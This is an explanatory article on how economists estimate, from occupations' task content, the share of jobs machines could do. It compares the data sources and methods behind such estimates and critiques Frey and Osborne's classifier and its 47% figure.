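# Task-based estimates of how many jobs machines could do, and how they are compared across countries

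## What these estimates measure

Task-based estimates of automation measure how much of a country's work machines could do. Economists break occupations into tasks, judge which tasks a machine could do, and add up the results across the workforce. The OECD (a body of mostly rich countries), the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund use such estimates to describe which workers a new technology may affect.

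Published estimates for the same country can differ widely. For the United States, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of employment at high risk of computerisation, using a classifier that scored 702 occupations. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the share of automatable US jobs at 9%, using what workers reported doing in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) placed 23% of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for exposure to current AI.

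A change in method, rather than in the American economy, explains the fall from 47% to 9% in three years. Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's approach but relaxed one major assumption, that machines displace whole occupations. When they let tasks differ from worker to worker, they found that even people in "high risk" occupations do some work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face, so they classified far fewer jobs as automatable. The 23% is harder to compare with the other two estimates because the technology and the question also changed. Mouchel and colleagues score whether AI could halve the time a task takes, which is a less demanding test than whether it could take over the job.

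### From occupations to tasks

By the 1990s economists had good evidence that firms and industries which bought computers also employed more college graduates. Many called this skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) repeated critics' complaint that this term labels the correlation without explaining it, and asked what computers do that makes graduates more useful. They proposed looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or sorting out a discrepancy. Economists who use this approach distinguish tasks, the pieces of work that go into making a good or service, from skills, which are what enable people to do them. An occupation combines several tasks.

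A task is routine, in their definition, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and much bookkeeping. A task is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Whether a task is routine has little to do with how hard people find it. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were both non-routine in 2003, though most adults do them without much thought. They also separated manual work from work with information, which gave four kinds of task, each with its own prediction.

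| | Routine | Non-routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work with information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual work | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

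A machine can take over part of a job without copying everything a person does. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took on many of a teller's functions although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

They tested the idea on US data from 1960 to 1998, matching census and survey records to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. They ranked jobs by their task content in 1960 and tracked the average rank over time. Between 1970 and 1998 it fell by 8.7 percentile points for routine cognitive tasks and rose by 11.5 for non-routine interactive ones. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also adopted computers faster, though that explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand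 towards college graduates from 1970 to 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same. This last finding matters most for later estimates, because counting only occupations would miss those changes.

Later models kept the task as the basic unit and added an account of which workers or machines do each task. In Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's 2011 model, tasks are ordered by complexity and workers have low, middle or high skill. The relative advantage of more skilled workers is greatest in the most complex tasks. New technology can make a group of workers better at what they do, or it can let equipment and software take over some of their tasks, and the two can have quite different effects on wages. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates the framework with a smartphone. Producing one involves designing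 it, making the chip, assembling the parts, checking the quality and shipping the product. Craft workers, low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots could do the assembly.

They add a third possibility, that technology creates new tasks for people, and their estimates suggest that this matters a good deal. Across 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, losing 10% of tasks to automation was associated with a 12% fall in relative wages and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person. Gaining 10% in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% rise in relative wages and a 26% rise in hours. Estimates of how many jobs machines could do generally cover only the tasks people could lose. Frey and Osborne, for example, state that they consider the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and look only at substitution.

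Machines can do far more than they could in 2003, when computers followed explicit rules. In 2013, Frey and Osborne scored occupations for automation by machine learning and mobile robots, and argued that legal writing and truck driving, both listed as non-routine in the table above, would soon be automatable. Researchers now mostly score what language models can do. Mouchel and colleagues assume an agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account.

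Task-based estimates assume that a list of tasks can represent a job. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) concede in *GPTs are GPTs*, the most widely used scoring of work for language models, that their analysis largely fails if the task breakdown misrepresents how people do their work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a task list leaves out tacit knowledge, trust, and whatever connects one task to the next. They cite an experiment in which three 2026 models applied the same 2023 scoring rules, and the average exposure they assigned differed 3.6-fold. The scores differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix thinking with physical work. That fits the objection, although such jobs might be harder to judge under any scheme.

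### The five steps

Nearly all the estimates follow the same procedure, and each step involves a choice that can move the result.

1. List the tasks of each occupation. Most researchers take the list from O*NET, which means that they start from a description of American work.
2. Score each task for what a machine can do. The judges may be experts, workers or language models. The question also varies: Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time for a task by at least half with no loss of quality.
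3. Combine the task scores into a score for the occupation. A plain average treats a task that fills the morning like one that comes up twice a year, so Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time.
4. Apply a threshold, or keep the scores as they are and take an average. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7.
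5. Weight by employment, so that an occupation with two million workers counts for more than one with two thousand.

Frey and Osborne combined the second and third steps. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled an occupation automatable only if they thought all of its tasks were. They then used a classifier to extend those labels to the remaining occupations. Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers' jobs, so two people with the same job title could get different scores.

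For a national average the last step comes down to one formula, here in the notation of Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, for a single country:

n = Σ c_j e_j / Σ c_j

Here c_j is the number of people who work in occupation j, e_j is that occupation's score, and the sums run over all occupations. The result, n, is the average occupation score across workers. The formula also covers estimates that use a threshold if e_j is replaced with 1 for occupations that score above the threshold and 0 for the rest.

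Suppose a workforce of 100 people has 40 clerks with a score of 0.75, 40 shop assistants with 0.65 and 20 nurses with 0.20. The average score is (30 + 26 + 4) / 100, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, 40% of workers count as at risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises that figure to 80%, with no change in the work or the technology. The average describes how far the technology applies to the work people currently do. It does not mean that 60% of the jobs are about to disappear.

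Murugan and colleagues estimate that n ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. They give each occupation the same score in every country, so the whole gap comes from differences in the c_j, that is, in how many people in each country farm, sell, or work in offices.

Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the US count from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, changing only how much credit some tasks receive. In those ratings, a language model could speed up some tasks by itself, while others would need extra software, deeper integration with a firm's systems, or the ability to handle images. Tasks in the second group conventionally get half credit, which puts 36.2 million workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count falls to 5.5 million with no credit and rises to 74.1 million with full credit, or roughly 4% and 57% of the workforce. That spread is wider than the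 one between 9% and 47%, even though the tasks, ratings and workers are the same. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the weight expresses how much unrealised potential should count today.

### Automatability, exposure, adoption and job loss

Suppose an accounts clerk spends part of each week entering invoices into a ledger. If software could read the invoices and make the entries, that task is automatable, whether or not the clerk's employer uses the software. If an AI tool would let the clerk finish in half the time, the task is exposed. Adoption happens when the firm introduces the tool and its staff use it. Job loss follows only if the firm then decides it needs fewer clerks, and it might instead give this clerk other work or take on more customers.

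The 47% figure measures automatability. Frey and Osborne describe these jobs as "potentially automatable" over "perhaps a decade or two", and they do not try to forecast how the mix of occupations will change. But on the same page they suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace the high-scoring occupations relatively soon, so readers had some reason to take the 47% as a prediction.

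Exposure is a looser idea, which Eloundou and colleagues define as a proxy for potential economic impact. They deliberately do not separate augmentation, where a technology raises a worker's output without replacing the worker, from displacement. A worker in a job with a high score could therefore get a pay rise or be dismissed. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that even a tool that makes people more productive at their current tasks can lower their wages if customers buy little more of the output when it gets cheaper.

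Adoption does not track exposure closely. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026), a study of how people set up AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so. GitHub's users are not typical of the workforce, so this may not hold elsewhere. People also use AI for tasks rated as not exposed. Of 1,288 tasks for which the AI company Anthropic had recorded meaningful use of its model Claude, Mouchel and colleagues' index rated 159 as not exposed, and the version they calibrated to this usage rated 304 as not exposed. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or paperwork, but the slow part is something else, so AI is useful without halving the time the whole task takes.

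After a firm adopts a technology, it still has to decide who or what does each task, so *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons not to read even their own 9% estimate as a forecast of job losses. Economic, legal and social obstacles slow the use of new technology, workers can switch to other tasks when machines arrive, and the technology creates jobs through demand for the new equipment and through firms that become more competitive.

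Official projections for the United States show that an occupation can be exposed to AI and still be expected to grow. In the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan matched a measure of AI exposure to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2023 to 2033. Accountants, engineers and information security analysts are among the more exposed workers, but the bureau projects that their numbers will grow. Payroll clerks, data-entry workers and customer service representatives are also exposed, and the bureau projects that their numbers will keep falling.

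## The data on what workers do

To estimate how much of a country's work machines could do, researchers need to know what people in each occupation do and how many people work in it. The counts are easier to find, because most governments run labour force surveys that record people's occupations. Far fewer governments keep a list of the tasks in each occupation. For countries without one, researchers either borrow another country's list, usually the American one, or use surveys that ask workers directly what they do.

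### Occupation databases

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET covers more than 900 occupations, and researchers mainly use three parts of it: task statements, work activities and abilities. Each task statement is specific to one occupation, and an occupation usually has 10 to 30 of them. Work activities, which include a set of 332 "intermediate" activities, are broader and shared by many occupations, so researchers can use them to compare occupations. The 52 abilities range from oral expression to arm-hand steadiness. Each ability has a rating from 1 to 5 for its importance to the job and another from 1 to 7 for the level the job requires. A lawyer and a receptionist may both depend on speaking well, but the lawyer needs to do it at a higher level.

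People in each occupation provide most of the information on tasks and activities through questionnaires, while trained analysts rate the abilities. O\*NET collects data continuously but revises only some occupations at a time, so some entries are always older than others. Lund and colleagues counted twelve quarterly updates since 2023, which re-rated, dropped or added tasks. Two studies that cite O\*NET can therefore use somewhat different task lists.

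The choice between abilities and tasks can matter a good deal. Laura Nurski's *AI @ work* (2025), a presentation from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, gives two descriptions of primary school teachers. One uses O\*NET's abilities, with importance on a scale of 0 to 100. Oral expression scores 91. Oral comprehension, written comprehension, written expression and problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong or soon will be) all score 75. The other description is a list of tasks from ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. It includes:

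- preparing lesson plans that follow the curriculum
- teaching children individually and in groups, and adapting to their needs
- keeping order and encouraging good working habits
- running sports, concerts and excursions
- attending staff meetings and conferring with other teachers

A measure based on abilities puts these teachers at the 77th percentile of occupations for exposure to language models, while one based on tasks puts them at the 43rd. The two measures also judge the technology differently, so the difference in data cannot explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. Teachers talk, read and write all day, and language models handle language well. But teachers' tasks also include keeping order in a classroom and taking thirty children on an excursion, which require much more than skill with language.

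*Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026) compares the size of three task lists. Dividing their totals gives the averages in the last column.

| Source | Occupations | Tasks | Average tasks per occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISCO-08 | 436 | 3,123 | 7 |
| O\*NET | about 900 | about 19,000 | 21 |
| Polish classification | about 2,500 | 29,753 | 12 |

ISCO-08 has the shortest task lists, but most national statistical offices align their own categories with it, so researchers can match its tasks to employment counts in almost any country. Poland's national classification has the same advantage because its six-digit codes map directly to ISCO-08. The Polish administration updates the classification regularly. It contains more tasks than ISCO-08 or O\*NET, but it divides them among many more occupations than O\*NET does, so its typical entry is shorter than O\*NET's.

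The ILO–NASK index, a 2025 measure of exposure to generative AI, uses the Polish list. The economists who built it argue that Polish jobs are a better guide to the rest of the world than American ones because Poland has features of both richer and poorer countries. That seems reasonable for middle-income countries but less so for the poorest ones, since the World Bank classes Poland as a high-income economy.

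Two other European databases play a smaller part. BERUFENET, an online careers reference run by Germany's Federal Employment Agency, describes occupations in Germany, including those that people enter through an apprenticeship. Researchers can use it to study German jobs without assuming that a German electrician does the same work as an American one. The European Commission's ESCO covers about 3,000 occupations in all the official EU languages. It lists the essential and optional skills and knowledge for each occupation and assigns each occupation to an ISCO-08 category. However, it lists skills rather than tasks, and it does not record how much of the working day workers spend using each skill.

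Some researchers have tried to build task lists in other ways. For its 2023 index, the ILO had a language model write tasks for ISCO-08 occupations and compared them with the official ones. Hurulle and Ekanayake think this could produce lists that fit a particular country, but warn that the lists would depend on the model's training data. Online job advertisements also show changes in what employers want almost as they happen, but they over-represent formal and white-collar jobs, so they are a poor guide to a country where most people farm or trade informally.

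O\*NET is the most widely used source. In 2025 Nurski and colleagues at CEPS reviewed twelve exposure indices for the European Commission, including those of Frey and Osborne and of Eloundou and colleagues. *Implications of AI for work, employment and social dialogue* (Nurski, 2025) reports that most of the twelve use O\*NET to describe occupations, while fewer use ISCO or ESCO. The indices also typically assume that a job has the same content in every sector and country. In the O\*NET programme's own review, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) found that 16 of their 19 core studies used O\*NET data in some form.

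Agreement between indices that use O\*NET is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. If O\*NET misdescribes an occupation, every index that relies on that entry starts from the same error, however carefully researchers score the technology.

Work missing from O\*NET is also missing from most of the research. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label the text, images and video used to train AI systems. Nurski writes that much of this work goes to countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. One such job is to outline every object in an image and then correct the outlines frame by frame in a video.

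Nurski cites a 2023 study by S. Bell, who interviewed data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa. AI software had taken over their most repetitive outlining and left them to guide and correct it. Many welcomed the change, though some found fixing a bad prediction more tiring than drawing the outline themselves. An index that takes its occupations from O\*NET has no score for these workers. O\*NET also lacks ratings for legislators and the armed forces, but those gaps affect few people in most countries.

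### Surveys of workers

In PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, interviewers ask people aged 16 to 65 how often they do certain tasks at work, and test their literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The samples are nationally representative. The first cycle ran in three rounds between 2011 and 2018, and the second took place in 2022 and 2023. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses data from 37 countries in the first cycle and 18 in the second, with 15 countries in both. For those 15, researchers can see how work within an occupation changed over several years, but they cannot track it annually, as they can track employment with a labour force survey.

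Few poor countries take part in PIAAC. The World Bank's STEP survey fills some of the gap, with interviews of people aged 15 to 64 in the cities of low- and middle-income countries. Lewandowski and colleagues use STEP data collected between 2012 and 2014 in twelve countries, including Bolivia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. For China they use the China Urban Labor Survey, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences carried out in 2016 and 2023 with task questions that match those in PIAAC and STEP.

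PIAAC and STEP cover similar ground, but often with different questions and answers.

| Subject | PIAAC | STEP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problems | How often do you face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve? Five answers, from "never" to "every day". | How often do you have tasks that need at least 30 minutes of thinking? The same five answers. |
| Manuals | How often do you read manuals or reference materials? The same five answers. | Do you regularly have to read instruction manuals? Yes or no. |
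| Physical work | How often do you work physically for a long period? The same five answers. | How physically demanding is your work? 1 to 10. |
| Freedom | How far can you change the order of your tasks? Five answers, from "not at all" to "to a very high extent". | How much freedom do you have to decide how you work? 1 to 10. |
| Own time | How often do you organise your own time? Five answers, from "never" to "every day". | No matching question. |

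The question about hard problems is comparable between STEP and PIAAC, but the one about manuals is not. A STEP respondent who reads a manual every morning and another who reads one every few weeks may both answer yes, while in PIAAC they would give different answers. If office workers in Kenya appear to read less than office workers in Poland, some of the difference could come from the questionnaires.

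*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) reports that an average of 38% of respondents across the STEP countries did not answer the reading questions, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. If the people who skipped the questions mostly read little at work, the remaining answers exaggerate how much reading a typical job involves. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore estimate the other task measures from questions about computer use, which have the same wording and answer options in both surveys and were answered by almost everyone.

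STEP covers only cities, and no statistical adjustment can recover the people it never interviewed. Both Lewandowski and colleagues and Gmyrek and colleagues therefore drop skilled farm workers from every country, including those where PIAAC did interview them, which keeps the comparison consistent. But this leaves the surveys providing the least information about farming, one of the main sources of work in many poor countries.

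The STEP interviews are also old. A shop assistant in Accra or Hanoi who told an interviewer in 2013 that the job involved no email may well use a smartphone at work today.

### Employment counts and occupation codes

Skill surveys are too small to show how many people work in each detailed occupation. Labour force surveys do this much better. Gmyrek and colleagues use a Mexican survey from 2023 with 782,654 observations and a Thai one from 2021 with 448,963, while their PIAAC file for the United States has 2,591. Labour force surveys generally include little about tasks, but they record each person's occupation as a code, which links the worker to that occupation's score.

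The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC, and most other countries use ISCO-08 or a national classification that resembles it. Both work like a postal address, with each extra digit narrowing the category. An orthopaedic surgeon would have these codes:

| Level | ISCO-08 | SOC (2018 version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadest | 2: Professionals (one of 10 groups) | 29-0000: Healthcare practitioners and technical occupations (one of 23) |
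| Second | 22: Health professionals (one of 43) | 29-1000: Healthcare diagnosing or treating practitioners (one of 98) |
| Third | 221: Medical doctors (one of 130) | 29-1240: Surgeons (one of 459) |
| Most detailed | 2212: Specialist medical practitioners (one of 436) | 29-1242: Orthopedic surgeons, except pediatric (one of 867) |

O\*NET adds two more digits to the SOC code, which lets it split some occupations further. This surgeon's code becomes 29-1242.00. Poland adds two digits to ISCO-08, where 221209, for example, is the Polish code for a doctor who specialises in general surgery. SOC and ISCO-08 divide work differently. ISCO-08 puts the surgeon in the same category as cardiologists and other specialist doctors. A researcher who wants to use American scores abroad therefore needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one system to those of the other.

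The detail in the worker counts limits how useful the scores are. In two-digit occupation codes, surgeons share a category with nurses, dentists, pharmacists and vets, so all of them must have the same score. Rich countries do not always have more detailed data. In the files that Gmyrek and colleagues use, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Zambia have four-digit codes, India and Ethiopia have three-digit codes, and Argentina and Brazil have two-digit codes. The PIAAC file for the United States has one-digit codes.

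For countries without usable individual records, researchers use ILOSTAT, the ILO's statistics database, which publishes employment by occupation at the one-digit and two-digit levels. Gmyrek and colleagues have individual records with four-digit codes for 50 countries. They add two-digit ILOSTAT tables and fill in the missing detail from similar countries, which brings their coverage to 135 countries with 67% of the world's employment. China is the largest country missing, and without it the study covers less than a third of employment in East Asia and the Pacific.

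Some of the counts are old too. The surveys in their collection date from 2013 for Albania, 2018 for Laos and 2019 for Turkey. A country's mix of occupations usually changes slowly, so a lag of a year or two should make little difference, but a lag of ten years could matter where people are leaving farm work quickly.

In the replication notes to *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2025) state that several of the World Bank's collections are for internal use only. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check estimates that use these files. Anyone can download the ILOSTAT tables and the PIAAC data.

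### Typical jobs and individual workers

An O\*NET entry describes a typical American job. If half of all bookkeepers spent the day entering figures and the other half mostly advised clients, the entry would show an occupation that involves some of each, and the whole occupation would be classified as above or below a threshold. PIAAC would record different answers from the two groups. Arntz and colleagues used such differences between workers to reach their figure of 9%.

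An occupation's typical tasks may also differ between countries. Hurulle and Ekanayake ask whether a paediatrician in the United States does the same work as one in a developing Asian country, who may have far more patients and far less equipment. They think the assumption that tasks are the same across countries is easier to defend for software engineers than for farmers, whose tasks depend on local soil, climate and available machinery.

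Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) links a language model's ratings of tasks to the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers report how important each task is to their own job. The resulting scores vary from worker to worker and describe British rather than American work.

Surveys leave out much of the detail of the work because interviewers have to ask a surgeon and a bus driver the same general questions. A PIAAC file may show that someone fills in forms every day, but not whether the forms are tax returns or accident reports, and a language model might be much more useful for one than for the other. Lewandowski and colleagues rebuilt an ability-based exposure index from PIAAC answers, but the lack of detail kept them from doing the same for the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which rely on tasks that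 mostly belong to a single occupation.

Small samples also make estimates for single occupations less reliable. The Polish PIAAC file that Gmyrek and colleagues use has four-digit codes but only 3,187 observations. That is an average of about seven people for each of ISCO-08's 436 categories, and many categories will have fewer, so two or three unusual respondents could change the results for a whole occupation. Researchers who compare many countries therefore tend to group workers at the two-digit level, and lose much of the detail that O\*NET provides.

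Surveys and databases also describe work after people have adopted earlier machines. Lewandowski and colleagues note that this could bias American data in either direction. Software may already have taken over some exposed tasks, which would make the remaining work look safer than it was. Or people may do more of a task because AI helps with it, which would make their jobs look more exposed. They consider the bias negligible in their own data because PIAAC's interviewers collected most of it before ChatGPT came out, which will not be true of the next cycle.

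## Frey and Osborne's classifier of 702 occupations

In 2013 firms had barely begun to use machine learning, so there were no employment data from which to estimate its effects. Frey and Osborne adapted methods from research on offshoring. Alan Blinder had read job descriptions and given each occupation a subjective score for how easily it could move abroad, while Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer had ranked occupations by a formula based on O\*NET ratings. Judgements like Blinder's are hard to replicate, and some formulas had implausibly ranked lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad and data-entry workers among the hardest. Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches by judging a small number of occupations by hand and using a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest.

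Ten years later, other publications had cited the paper almost 12,000 times, according to Dunn in *Carl Benedikt Frey*. Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that researchers have also applied its scores to the workforces of Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and many other countries. Any fault in the original scores therefore affects many other estimates.

### Seventy labels and nine ratings

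Frey and Osborne started from the 903 occupations in the 2010 version of O\*NET. They merged some to match the official employment counts and dropped catch-all categories that had no ratings. That left 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment.

They then chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job's description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They made some allowance for employers simplifying the work first, as builders do when they assemble parts of a house in a factory, where conditions are more predictable for robots than on a building site. The 37 occupations that received a 1 included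 cashiers, accountants, taxi drivers and loan officers, while the 33 that received a 0 included nurses, lawyers, plumbers and waiters.

To extend these labels, Frey and Osborne needed measures that exist for every occupation. They argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task outside three areas they called bottlenecks. They picked nine O\*NET measures to represent these bottlenecks.

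| Bottleneck | Why machines found it hard in 2013 | O\*NET measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Robots struggled to identify and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes, or to recover after dropping something. | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Programs could produce new combinations of ideas, but nobody could define a valuable one clearly enough to put it into code. | Originality; fine arts |
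| Social intelligence | Programs were poor at recognising emotions and responding to them, and could not pass for human even in a text chat. | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

For eight of the nine variables, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET's rating of the level a job requires. Screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates quickly requires a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level. The ninth variable measures how often people have to work in a cramped space.

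### How the classifier produces a probability

A Gaussian process classifier treats each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings, and assumes that occupations close to each other probably have the same label. If most of an occupation's neighbours are labelled 1, it gets a high probability. If no labelled occupations are nearby, its probability stays close to 0.5 because there is little evidence for either label.

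The user has to define what "close" means. Frey and Osborne tried several definitions and chose one called the exponentiated quadratic. Linda Perkio, an Oxford engineering student whom Osborne supervised, used the same one in a 2015 project. In Perkio's *The Future of Work* it amounts to this formula for the similarity of two occupations, x and x′:

k(x, x′) = γ² exp(−½ Σ (x_i − x′_i)² / ℓ_i²)

The sum runs over the ratings, and γ sets the overall scale. Each rating i has its own length scale, ℓ_i, which controls how quickly similarity falls as the difference between two occupations on that rating grows. With a short length scale, even a small difference greatly reduces similarity. The software sets these values to fit the labels.

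The model uses the similarities and the labels to estimate a hidden score f for every occupation and the uncertainty in that score. It then converts each score into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Ordinary logistic regression uses the same conversion, but its score is a weighted sum of the ratings. The Gaussian process can also fit patterns in which, for example, persuasion matters only in jobs that need little dexterity.

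The experts labelled waiters 0, but cashiers and dishwashers 1. In the data that Perkio used, waiters rate 27 out of 100 on originality, close to cashiers at 29 and dishwashers at 21, and far below lawyers at 52. Using all nine ratings, the model gave waiters a probability of 0.94, despite their label. Frey and Osborne intended the model's results to be able to differ from the labels in this way. They regarded each label as an imperfect guess at whether a job is truly automatable, which nobody can check until someone automates it, and they expected the overall pattern to correct some of the wrong guesses.

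In Frey and Osborne's appendix, six of the 70 occupations have probabilities on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels. Waiters, maids, hunters and trappers, and transport and storage managers moved above 0.5, while surveyors and judicial law clerks moved below it. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) say that the algorithm was right about waiters and the experts were wrong. They cite the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, though one chain shows only that some restaurants can manage without them.

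To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 labels, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. Their model averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression. This means it would rank a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0 about 89% of the time.

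The test shows that the labels follow a pattern and that the nine ratings capture much of it, but not that the labels are right. If the experts overrated what software could do with financial work, they would probably have made the same mistake about accountants, loan officers and credit analysts. A model trained on some of those labels would then score well by repeating the mistake on the others. Accuracy is probably lower on the other 632 occupations, because the 70 in the test were the ones that seemed easiest to judge.

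### What the 47% counts

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. This put 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. Most transport, office and factory jobs were in the high-risk group, along with many in sales, services and construction. Pay and education were much lower in high-risk occupations, so Frey and Osborne expected the next wave of automation to affect low-wage jobs, whereas earlier computers had mainly replaced middle-wage ones.

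The model gives waiters a probability of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance that the occupation belongs with the fully automatable ones. This does not mean that machines could do 94% of a waiter's tasks or replace 94% of waiters. The 47% includes all workers in every occupation above the cut-off, so aircraft mechanics at 0.71 count as fully as telemarketers at 0.99.

Several large occupations fall just short of the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, including janitors at 0.66 and delivery drivers at 0.69. The experts had labelled delivery drivers fully automatable. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a 2017 survey that reused the 70 occupations, reports a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 94% for the classifier. Those percentages match the appendix at the 0.7 cut-off, where 30 of the 37 occupations labelled 1 and two of the 33 labelled 0 count as high risk. They are based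 on labels the model had already seen, so they are a weaker test than the AUC.

The data give no reason to choose a cut-off of 0.7 over the alternatives. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share at different cut-offs, using slightly different employment counts, and got 64% at 0.5, 48% at 0.7 and 31% at 0.9. They also fitted a non-linear version of logistic regression to the same 70 labels, which gave 55% at 0.7 and still 51% at 0.9.

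The time horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" is even vaguer. Frey and Osborne read the probabilities as a rough timeline, and because most occupations scored near 0 or near 1, they described two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. Jobs with middling scores would be automated gradually as robots became more dexterous, and the second wave would come only when machines had creative and social intelligence.

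Coelli and Borland think the two clusters are more likely a by-product of the method, because the experts divided the 70 occupations almost evenly between 1 and 0, and a logistic model pushes predictions towards those ends. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) supports this view. It replaced the yes-or-no labels with a model of fractional values, which barely changed the ranking of occupations but moved the probabilities towards the middle and left few workers at high risk. The paper attributes most of the gap between the 47% and the later 9% to the choice of model.

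Osborne and Frey reply that the clusters reflect the model's confidence, which they say is justified by its success in predicting labels it was not trained on. This is a fair defence of the classifier, but it does not support the timeline, because a model can predict with high confidence how experts would label a job without containing any information about when a machine will do it.

### One score for every worker

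The method classifies whole occupations, though it can look task-based because the nine ratings describe what people do at work. O\*NET gives one set of ratings per occupation, the experts gave one label per occupation, and the model returns one probability per occupation. Frey and Osborne acknowledged in 2013 that they did not capture differences between workers in the same occupation.

Osborne and Frey doubt that differences within an occupation matter much. They argue that taxi drivers and cashiers do essentially the same job everywhere, and that firms can standardise work to suit a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different things depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. The argument is convincing for drivers and cashiers but less so for accountants, whose jobs vary more.

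The lack of task scores also makes the results hard to inspect. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) tries to infer task scores from the job scores. It assigns each task a probability, requiring that the weighted average of a job's tasks equal the job's published score and that similar tasks have similar probabilities. Some of the published scores look suspicious. For example, compensation and benefits managers score 0.96, while human resources managers, who do closely related work, score 0.0055. Frey and Osborne's appendix contains other odd pairs, such as barbers at 0.80 and hairdressers at 0.11.

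### Doubts about the labels

Coelli and Borland trace most of the problems to the 70 labels. Frey and Osborne did not report how they combined the experts' opinions, and some labels are hard to reconcile with the job descriptions. Accountants and auditors received a 1, which requires every task to be automatable, yet their tasks in O\*NET include interviewing workers, designing record-keeping systems, and judging whether a firm's activities reflect its objectives.

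Coelli and Borland also object to the condition about big data, which required the experts to assume that the necessary information was available, because finding it is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 analytical or professional occupations that received a 1, 12 have average or above-average O\*NET ratings for "getting information". They also suspect that specialists in a technology tend to overrate its effects, although their evidence for this comes from other fields, such as surgery, where surgeons judged their own treatments.

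The labels also resemble the older division between routine and non-routine work more closely than Frey and Osborne's argument suggests. Coelli and Borland class 20 of the 70 occupations as routine, and all of those except plumbers are labelled 1. This overlap may help explain why Coelli and Borland found that the scores explained little of the change in US employment beyond what the routine categories already explained.

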